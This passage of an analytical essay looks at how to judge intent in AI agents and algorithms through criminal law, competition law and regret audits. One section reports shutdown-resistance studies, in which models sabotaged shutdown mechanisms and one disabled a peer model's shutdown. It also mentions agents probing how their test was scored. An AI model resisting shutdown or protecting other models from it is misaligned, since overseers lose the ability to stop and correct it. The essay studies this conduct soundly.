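In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) combined a computable best policy with an attempt to read the agent's beliefs. They asked GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI language model, to move to a goal square on grids with varying numbers of walls. The model received the whole grid as text, and a standard search program found the best moves.

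They also trained a small neural network, called a probe, to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal activity. The probe identified about 70% of squares correctly. It usually placed the agent and the goal within two squares of their true positions but was poor at finding walls. Arghal and colleagues then computed the best moves on this decoded map:

| Grid size | Moves optimal on the true grid | Moves optimal on the decoded map | Mistakes on the true grid that were optimal on the decoded map |
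|---|---|---|---|
| 7 × 7 | 97.3% | 90.1% | 48.3% |
| 9 × 9 | 95.2% | 88.2% | 42.4% |
| 11 × 11 | 84.1% | 77.3% | 74.2% |
| 13 × 13 | 79.4% | 78.5% | 64.5% |
| 15 × 15 | 78.7% | 78.5% | 60.1% |

Arghal and colleagues infer from the last column, which averages 57.9%, that many of the model's failures came from a wrong map of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness. But some mistakes would fit a wrong map by chance. Two of the four moves usually lead towards the goal on an open grid, and only one does in a maze, so an arbitrary wrong map might fit between a quarter and a half of the mistakes.

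The true grid also predicts the model's moves slightly better than the decoded map does. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the probe loses information by choosing a single position each for the agent and the goal. When they allowed several likely positions, the decoded maps accounted for more moves than the true grid did, although allowing more positions makes it easier for any move to count as optimal. When they edited the model's internal activity in a single layer, at the places where the probe read the map, the model's moves did not change, so it may not use the information in the form the probe finds.

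In their behavioural tests, a useless key placed on the grid distracted the model. The success rate alone would not have shown this, because the model still reached the goal 98.9% of the time. But it picked up the key in 17% of runs, and three quarters of its wasted moves were towards the key. They suspect that it had learned from its training data that keys help players progress in games.

### Self-preservation or confused instructions

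An investigator can sometimes narrow a dispute over motive by changing the agent's instructions, without computing the best policy. In 2025 Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, gave language models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. According to *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*, OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown mechanism in 79 of the first 100 runs. The model could have been trying to keep itself running or to finish the maths.

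Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* examines a similar set-up, mainly with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers read the model's written reasoning and found that, even after an advance warning to allow shutdown, it disobeyed because it thought it still had to complete the task or save its progress. They tested this explanation by changing the prompt, with 1,000 runs of each version:

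| Version | Runs in which Gemini complied at once |
|---|---|
| no advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| advance instruction to allow shutdown | 84% |
| shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| the same, and the model will be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| original instructions, but shutdown comes after the task is finished | 100% |

The researchers counted any action except immediately asking for the next problem as a failure to comply, even an attempt to submit answers early. Gemini's 7% compliance rate therefore doesn't mean that it sabotaged the mechanism in the other 93% of runs. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini complied in all 500 runs of each of the last three versions.

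The last version is close to a counterfactual test of reasons, like those Ward and colleagues ran on GPT-4. Finishing the maths removes the reason to resist shutdown for a model that resisted only to complete it, but not for a model with a goal of surviving. There was no resistance in 1,000 runs of that version, so the true rate is probably below 0.3%. Giving shutdown priority is a weaker test, because it clears up a confusion but also adds a reason to comply, which could outweigh a weak survival goal. Google DeepMind accepts that such a goal remains possible. Gemini also often considered whether the shutdown was part of the puzzle, and the behaviour of a model that doubts the threat is little evidence of how it would respond to a real one.

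A critic of the analysis objected that avoiding shutdown to finish a task is exactly the behaviour that worries people, since staying switched on is useful for almost any goal. The formal test of reasons partly supports this objection, because it implies that a model that disables the shutdown script to finish its maths intends to prevent the shutdown as a means. But the experiments are evidence that the model had no strong wish to survive for its own sake.

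Clearer instructions did not always remove resistance. Palisade's follow-up, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, covers more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models and confirms that the wording and position of the instruction matter. But Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* reports that Grok 4's resistance rose from 93% to 97% when Palisade told models that allowing shutdown took priority over "literally any other instruction". Google DeepMind tried Palisade's clearer prompts in its own set-up and found that they worked less well than the prompts it had written itself. This supports Google DeepMind's view that behaviour depends heavily on wording, but it doesn't explain Grok 4's motive.

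The same disagreement has continued with newer models. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) describes Google DeepMind research in which sabotage for self-preservation almost disappeared when the prompts didn't stress the importance of the goal. Researchers at Berkeley and Santa Cruz studied whether models protect one another, and one of them, Song, told Fortune that their prompts contained no such language. Gemini 3 Flash still disabled another model's shutdown mechanism in 99.7% of trials when the two had a history of friendly interactions. Such language therefore can't explain this result, but Gemini may have disabled the mechanism for some reason other than protecting its peer. One test would be to tell Gemini that a complete copy of the other model will keep running either way. If its goal was to protect its peer, it should interfere less often.

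Investigators of a real incident may have to rely more on what the agents wrote. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the Hugging Face incident in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, an inquiry by the evaluation group METR with Redwood Research. They judged that the OpenAI agents involved seemed motivated mainly by learning how their test was scored, not by stealing its answers. They based this mainly on the agents' messages and about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and written reasoning. They analysed this material largely with AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

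## What a finding of intent must show in law

A court convicting someone must find the particular mental state that the offence requires, and intent is only one of several. The scheme that now dominates American criminal law comes, as Antill (2022) notes, from a model statute that the American Law Institute introduced in 1962. That statute, the *Model Penal Code*, lists four ways of being at fault for a result. The last column below shows which number from the crosswalk model bears on each:

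| Level of fault | What the prosecution must prove | Relevant number |
|---|---|---|
| purpose | causing the result was the person's "conscious object" | intention quotient |
| knowledge | the person was aware that the result was practically certain | P_agent, by the agent's own beliefs |
| recklessness | the person consciously disregarded a substantial and unjustifiable risk, a gross deviation from how a law-abiding person would act | P_agent by the agent's beliefs, compared with a law-abiding driver's |
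| negligence | the person should have been aware of such a risk, and missing it was a gross deviation from reasonable care | P_agent by the facts, compared with a careful driver's |

Under the Code, "intentionally" means purposely, and proof of a higher level also satisfies any lower one.

A high quotient is relevant to purpose, but it can't distinguish purpose from knowledge. If an agent's conduct makes a result 99% likely and it could have prevented the result altogether, its quotient is at least 0.99, whether it aimed at the result or merely tolerated it. But a high quotient doesn't show that the result was practically certain. The car that accelerates in both states has a quotient of 1, but its chance of a collision from *Far* is only 0.72.

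A low quotient doesn't rule out recklessness. The earlier car that speeds up on the approach and then brakes has a low quotient, but a prosecutor would point out that it has ten more collisions in every 100 approaches than a car that brakes throughout. Whether that risk was unjustifiable depends on why the car was hurrying, for example to take someone to hospital, and the quotient doesn't represent the reason.

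Under the Code, a mistake of fact is also a defence if it rules out the mental state that the offence requires. A careful robot with a false map would therefore lack purpose and knowledge, although it might still be negligent. But the Code applies to natural persons and, where relevant, to corporations and associations. A robot or a car is none of these, so a finding about its purpose would matter mainly in a case against its maker or owner.

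### Legal definitions for algorithms

Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, defines three kinds of intent. An agent directly intends what it aims at. It obliquely intends a side effect that it knows will almost certainly come with what it aims at. Ulterior intent concerns a further act or result, as when a burglar enters a house meaning to steal. Ashton starts from legal precedent because he thinks definitions drawn from psychology or ethics would be less likely to protect programmers in court.

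English cases and textbooks set several conditions for direct intent. An agent can intend an outcome as a means to something else, without wanting it for its own sake. In a 1960 case, a man bribed a mayor to expose corruption, and the court held that he had intended to corrupt a public official. The outcome need not be likely either. An assassin who fires from so far away that he will probably miss still intends the death if he hits. Under the agency threshold of Cano Córdoba and colleagues, we could not judge whether that shot was intentional. Finally, the test is what the accused foresaw rather than what a reasonable person would have foreseen.

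The standard example of oblique intent is a man who puts a bomb on an aircraft to collect the insurance. He does not want to kill the passengers, but he knows that they will almost certainly die if the bomb explodes. Their deaths are a by-product under the counterfactual test of reasons, but oblique intent can still be enough for murder in England. Ashton (2021), in *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent*, therefore applies the definitions of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner and of Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues to this example, and suggests adding a definition of oblique intent to each.

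The wording matters if the bomb is unreliable. If it has a 30% chance of exploding, the deaths are not practically certain when the man plants it, so the American definition of knowledge, read literally, doesn't fit. In 1993 the Law Commission, which advises on reform of English law, proposed a wording that depends on whether the man knew the deaths would follow in the ordinary course of events if he achieved his purpose. He did, so he intends them. This wording needs an exception for a father who throws his child from a burning house to save its life, knowing that the fall will cause serious injury. Ashton reports a proposal that nobody should count as obliquely intending a result that it was their purpose to avoid.

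Ashton expects oblique intent to be easier to establish in an algorithm than direct intent, because a court needn't identify what the algorithm was aiming at. The court must still establish what the algorithm foresaw. He thinks this should be observable in many programs, but "model-free" reinforcement learning trains a program to choose rewarding actions without explicitly predicting their results. An investigator could find no forecast of a collision in such a program, even if it reliably drives at people.

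Algorithms can't commit crimes, so Ashton's definitions would not by themselves make anyone guilty. He suggests the definitions would make it harder for owners to claim they didn't know what their algorithm was doing, since the law sometimes treats wilful blindness to a fact as knowledge of it.

### Questioning a driving program

A lawyer can ask a human witness hypothetical questions, but the witness may lie or not know the answer. *'Put the Car on the Stand'* (2023), by Judson and colleagues, describes how to ask a program such questions. The investigator chooses a critical moment, describes a family of scenarios and specifies a behaviour, such as braking.

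The software runs the program with symbols in place of actual inputs. At each branch, it records the condition for taking it, such as "distance less than 12". This gives a logical formula for all the program's possible decisions at that moment. The software adds the investigator's scenarios to the formula and passes it to a solver, a tool that determines whether a formula can be true. The investigator can exclude what actually happened and check whether the program *would* have shown the behaviour in every remaining scenario, or *might* have in at least one.

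Suppose she wants to know whether the car would have braked for a pedestrian at any distance between 5 and 15 m. A hundred simulated runs could all show the car braking and still miss a narrow range where it doesn't. The solver checks every distance at once, and if the answer is no, it can give a counterexample, perhaps a pedestrian at 12.4 m.

This method examines the program's decisions rather than their consequences, so it needs neither P_max nor a model of how pedestrians move. That makes it well suited to the test of reasons. The investigator can find out whether the car would still have accelerated if its sensors had shown the pedestrian back on the pavement. She could also investigate recklessness by changing only the program's estimate of the risk. She still has to decide which questions matter, and a court has to decide what the answers imply about fault.

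### Prices with no innocent explanation

Competition lawyers already infer a firm's aims from how far its conduct falls short of a lawful alternative. In predatory pricing, a powerful firm charges so little that a rival stops competing, then raises its prices. Firms also cut prices to compete honestly, so a price cut alone does not prove that a firm intended to drive out a rival.

The leading European case concerns AKZO, a Dutch chemicals group with about half the market for organic peroxides, which manufacturers use mainly in plastics. A smaller British firm, ECS, sold one of these chemicals to both flour mills and plastics makers. In late 1979 AKZO's managers threatened to cut prices for flour additives, below cost if necessary, unless ECS left the plastics market. About a year later, AKZO began offering low prices to ECS's flour customers. The European Commission fined AKZO 10 million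 ECU in 1985, and AKZO appealed.

In *AKZO Chemie BV v Commission of the European Communities* (1991), the Court of Justice of the European Communities set out two rules for dominant firms, based on two measures of cost per unit. Average variable cost covers only expenses that change with output, such as raw materials. Average total cost also includes a share of fixed expenses, such as rent.

A dominant firm's price is abusive if it is below average variable cost. The Court reasoned that every extra sale at such a price adds to the firm's losses, so the firm has no interest in charging it except to eliminate competitors and raise prices later. A price above average variable cost but below average total cost is abusive only if it is part of a plan to eliminate a competitor. Such a price could make sense for a firm that has to pay fixed costs such as rent anyway, so the price alone doesn't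 show the firm's aim. A document in a later appeal, on the legal research site Lexploria, quotes a lower EU court as saying that prices below average variable cost "give grounds for assuming" an aim to eliminate, which is a softer phrase than the Court used in 1991.

AKZO's main offers to Allied Mills, a group of mills that had bought from ECS, fell between the two measures. These are the figures for 1981, in pounds per tonne:

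| Product | Average variable cost | Price offered | Average total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| benzoyl peroxide, 16% | 298.30 | 517.90 | 557.90 |
| potassium bromate, 10% | 229.60 | 314.90 | 350.34 |
| vitamin mix | 541.02 | 565.00 | 665.86 |

The Commission had treated wages as a variable cost, but the Court accepted AKZO's view that they were fixed, because its wage bill hadn't risen and fallen with output. On AKZO's figures, the price of the vitamin mix was only £24 above average variable cost, so counting wages as variable might have put it under the stricter rule.

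The Court therefore needed evidence of a plan. Besides the threats, it relied on a note showing that AKZO had calculated its offers to be well below ECS's prices. A firm that wanted only to win the order would have cut its price no further than necessary. The Court was comparing AKZO's conduct with the best way to pursue the aim AKZO claimed to have.

AKZO had itself proposed a comparison of this kind. It argued that a price should be lawful if it covers variable costs and the firm reasonably expects any other price, or no sale at all, to bring in less profit in the short term. The Court didn't adopt this test. Phlips and Moras (1993), in *The AKZO Decision*, dispute the Court's reading of the facts and argue that the Commission's own account describes active competition, not predation. But *AKZO CASE* (2022) reports that AKZO had calculated that it would lose about 170,000 guilders a year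 if its low offers won the business of Allied Mills and the large independent mills.

### Malice without a workable plan

A low price and a bad motive are not enough to prove predatory pricing in American courts. In *Brooke Group Ltd. v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco Corp.* (1993), the cigarette maker Liggett claimed that Brown & Williamson had sold cheap cigarettes at a loss to make Liggett raise its own prices. The Supreme Court held that a plaintiff must prove both that the price was below an appropriate measure of the defendant's costs and that the defendant had a reasonable prospect of recouping its losses through higher prices later. Under the Sherman Act, the main American competition statute, the second requirement is a "dangerous probability" of recoupment. The parties agreed to use average variable cost, so the Court didn't decide which measure is correct.

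Brown & Williamson wasn't liable, even though the evidence could have supported findings that it meant to harm competition and had priced below cost for 18 months. With 11 or 12% of the market, it would have shared the gains from any later price rise with its competitors, so the industry would have had to earn about $9 in extra profits for Brown & Williamson to recover each $1 it had spent. The Court said that even "pure malice" towards a competitor isn't enough for liability. It also gave weight to the harm of wrongly finding firms liable, because firms that fear a lawsuit may stop cutting prices, which would hurt the consumers the law is meant to protect.

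Recoupment is partly a test of harm, since customers gain from low prices that never rise. It is also evidence about the firm's aim, because a rational firm would be unlikely to take losses it couldn't recover.

### A price cut under four tests

Economists and lawyers have proposed two more general tests. Under the profit-sacrifice test, conduct is suspect if the firm gave up profit it could have earned lawfully in another way and could make up the loss only by weakening a rival. Under the "no economic sense" test, conduct is unlawful if it would have been unprofitable without its tendency to eliminate competition. The first test compares the firm's conduct with its best alternative, while the second compares it with not acting.

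Suppose a firm charges £11 for a product with an average variable cost of £6 and fixed costs of £2,000 a month. While its rival stays in business, it would sell these quantities:

| Price | Units a month | Income above variable cost | Change from charging £11 | Shortfall from the best price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £11 | 700 | £3,500 | 0 | £500 |
| £10 | 1,000 | £4,000 | +£500 | 0 |
| £9 | 1,200 | £3,600 | +£100 | £400 |
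| £7 | 1,600 | £1,600 | −£1,900 | £2,400 |
| £5 | 2,000 | −£2,000 | −£5,500 | £6,000 |

The fixed costs are the same at every price, so they don't affect the comparisons, but they do raise average total cost to £7.25 at a price of £7. If the firm is dominant and cuts its price from £11, the tests give these results:

| New price | AKZO rules | *Brooke Group*, using variable cost | Profit sacrifice | No economic sense |
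|---|---|---|---|---|
| £9 | lawful | lawful | suspect | lawful |
| £7 | abusive if part of a plan | lawful | suspect | unlawful |
| £5 | abusive | unlawful if recoupment is likely | suspect | unlawful |

The firm earns £100 a month more at £9 than it did before, so the cut is profitable even if the rival stays. But it would have earned another £400 at £10, so the cut is still suspect under the profit-sacrifice test.

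Suppose the firm charges £5 for six months, at a total sacrifice of £36,000, and the rival leaves. The firm then raises its price to £12 and sells 1,100 units a month, for a monthly profit of £6,600, which is £2,600 more than in its best month with the rival present. At that rate it recovers its sacrifice in about 14 months. If a new competitor arrives six months after the price rise, the firm has recovered only £15,600. An American court would find no liability if it thought such early entry had been likely from the start, even though the firm had priced below cost and hoped to ruin its rival.

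### Promotions, learning and mistakes

A firm can lose money now for reasons that don't depend on a rival leaving the market. Selling at £5 for a month sacrifices £6,000, but if that attracts customers who go on to buy 300 more units a month at £10, the firm makes an extra £1,200 a month in profit and recovers the money in five months. Or, if staff learn from the extra production how to save £1 on every unit, the firm can go back to selling 1,000 units a month and recover the £6,000 in six months.

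The natural reply is to count all the later profits the firm would earn if the rival stayed in the market. This clears both firms, but it replaces a check of the accounts with a forecast, and a firm accused of predation has an incentive to forecast that its customers will stay loyal. Fixed rules based on cost are cruder, but managers can apply them before they set a price.

Intent is harder to judge when the manager has made an honest mistake. She might charge £7 because she expects to sell 4,200 units a month, which would bring in £4,200 above variable cost, more than the £4,000 available at £10. If she sells only 1,600, she has sacrificed £2,400 a month, although she expected to sacrifice nothing. As with the robot's map, an investigator needs separate evidence of what she believed. This is why a forecast written before the price cut, like the one in AKZO's files, is better evidence than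 an explanation offered afterwards.

These tests can also miss exclusion that costs the firm nothing. If the most profitable price also ruins a rival, a firm that wanted the rival gone would charge that price and sacrifice no profit.

### Regret audits of pricing algorithms

In simulations, pricing algorithms have learned to keep prices above the competitive level without exchanging messages. Under American law, high prices generally count as illegal collusion only if there was an express agreement, and these algorithms may not have made one.

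Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, propose auditing each seller separately. They treat a seller as not colluding if it responds to the market, including its rivals' prices, in roughly the most profitable way. The audit measures regret, the extra profit the seller could have made by pricing differently while everyone else's behaviour stayed the same.

They use a version called calibrated regret. For every price that the seller used, the auditor finds the single replacement that would have earned most over all the rounds in which the seller used it. If *c* is the cost of a unit and *x*ₜ(*p*) is the quantity that the seller would have sold at price *p* in round *t*, then

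regret = max over σ of (1/*T*) Σ [ (σ(*p*ₜ) − *c*) · *x*ₜ(σ(*p*ₜ)) − (*p*ₜ − *c*) · *x*ₜ(*p*ₜ) ],

where σ assigns a replacement to each price and the sum runs over *T* rounds. A competent seller's regret should shrink towards zero as it learns.

A simpler measure would compare the seller only with the best single price, but Hartline and colleagues show that a colluding seller could pass this test. In their example, one seller can recognise buyers who won't pay much. It charges them 0.30 and everyone else 0.66, the same as its rival. No single price would have earned more, so the seller has no regret by that measure. Its calibrated regret is positive, because it would have earned more by charging 0.60 instead of 0.66 each time.

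For each round, the auditor needs the probability of the algorithm choosing each price, the price it charged and the quantity it sold. To estimate sales at other prices, the auditor gives rare observations more weight, so each sale at a price charged one round in ten counts ten times. This works only if the algorithm charges every price now and then.

The regulator may not know the seller's costs, so the auditor uses whichever cost in a permitted range gives the lowest regret. The seller passes if that regret, plus a margin for statistical error, is no more than twice a tolerated level *r*. A pass means the seller's prices would look competitive at some permitted cost. A seller may fail because it colluded, priced badly or supplied too little data. Hartline and colleagues think regulators could still require sellers to pass, because algorithms that achieve low regret already exist and sellers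 can adapt other algorithms to collect the data.

The amount of data could be enormous. If there are *k* possible prices up to a maximum *p̄*, the algorithm tries each at least a fraction π of the time, and the auditor accepts an error rate of α, this many rounds are sufficient:

*T* = 2 · ln(2*k*²/α) · (*k* · *p̄*/*r*)² · (1/π + 1)².

The audit takes about 170 billion rounds with ten prices up to 1, a tolerated regret of 0.01, an error rate of 5% and each price tried at least 1% of the time. Trying unprofitable prices more often would reduce that number, but it costs money and so adds to the regret being measured.

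Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, drop the requirement that the seller try every price. For an untried price, the auditor assumes the highest sales that the data allow. These are the sales at the nearest lower price the seller did use, since a higher price never sells more. Suppose a shop with a unit cost of £1 sells to 60% of visitors at £2.99 and 40% at £3.99, earning about £1.20 per visitor either way. The auditor assumes that the shop would also sell to 60% at £3.50 and earn £1.50, so its "pessimistic" regret is at least 30p. The shop can reduce this regret by trying £3.50 and showing that fewer people buy.

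In the refined paper, Hartline and colleagues also test what happens when the regulator is unsure about costs. They had two simulated sellers, with costs of 0.1 and 0.2, use a common learning algorithm for a million rounds, and repeated the experiment 100 times. In most runs the sellers settled on prices of 0.60 and 0.65, above the most profitable competitive outcome of 0.50 and 0.55.

The first seller earned 0.169 a round at these prices. If it had charged 0.50 while its rival stayed at 0.65, it would have earned about 0.175, so it gave up roughly 0.006 a round. But if its cost had been 0.3, then 0.60 would have been its best available price and its regret would have been zero. The audit estimated its regret at about 0.012 at the true cost and 0.003 at a cost of 0.3. With a cutoff of 0.006, the seller fails if the regulator knows its cost and passes if the regulator considers 0.3 plausible.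 (This comparison leaves out the margin for error. With it, a million rounds would be far too few for the seller to pass at any cost.) Hartline and colleagues suggest that regulators investigate what costs are reasonable in the market, and that pricing software could log the costs its users enter.

The audit also applies to a record of what happened, whereas the intention quotient applies to a policy. A seller that tosses a coin to choose between a colluding algorithm and an honest one would pass the audit if it happened to run the honest one. Hartline and colleagues accept this, arguing that no one can tell from observable data what the algorithm would have done if the coin had landed the other way.

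### Falling short of the innocent aim

Profit tests and regret audits measure how far an agent fell short of the best conduct for an innocent aim. The intention quotient measures how close it came to the best conduct for a harmful one. The courier robots show how the two can disagree:

| Building and robot | Route | Quotient for breaking the vase | Minutes lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| original, hurried or vase-breaker | A | 1 | 0 |
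| vase moved, hurried | A | 0 | 0 |
| vase moved, vase-breaker | B | 1 | 2 |
| vase moved, robot that plans badly | C | 0.33 | 4 |

In the original building, the quotient wrongly indicates that the hurried robot intends to break the vase, and the time lost fails to identify the robot that does intend to. After the vase has moved, the robot that plans badly loses the most time, although it isn't trying to break anything.

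An investigator could require both kinds of evidence, much as American courts require both a loss and a workable way of profiting from it. She would look for a robot that gave up time and got a much better chance of breaking the vase in return. Only the vase-breaker on route B fits this. A robot that took B because it wrongly believed A was blocked would also fit, so she would still have to check the robot's beliefs.

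Competition lawyers also have an advantage, because they can usually take a firm's innocent aim to be profit and estimate that profit from the accounts. A self-driving car may have several innocent aims, including speed, comfort, fuel economy and passenger safety, and an investigator has to know how the car weighs them against one another before she can say what it gave up to hit someone.
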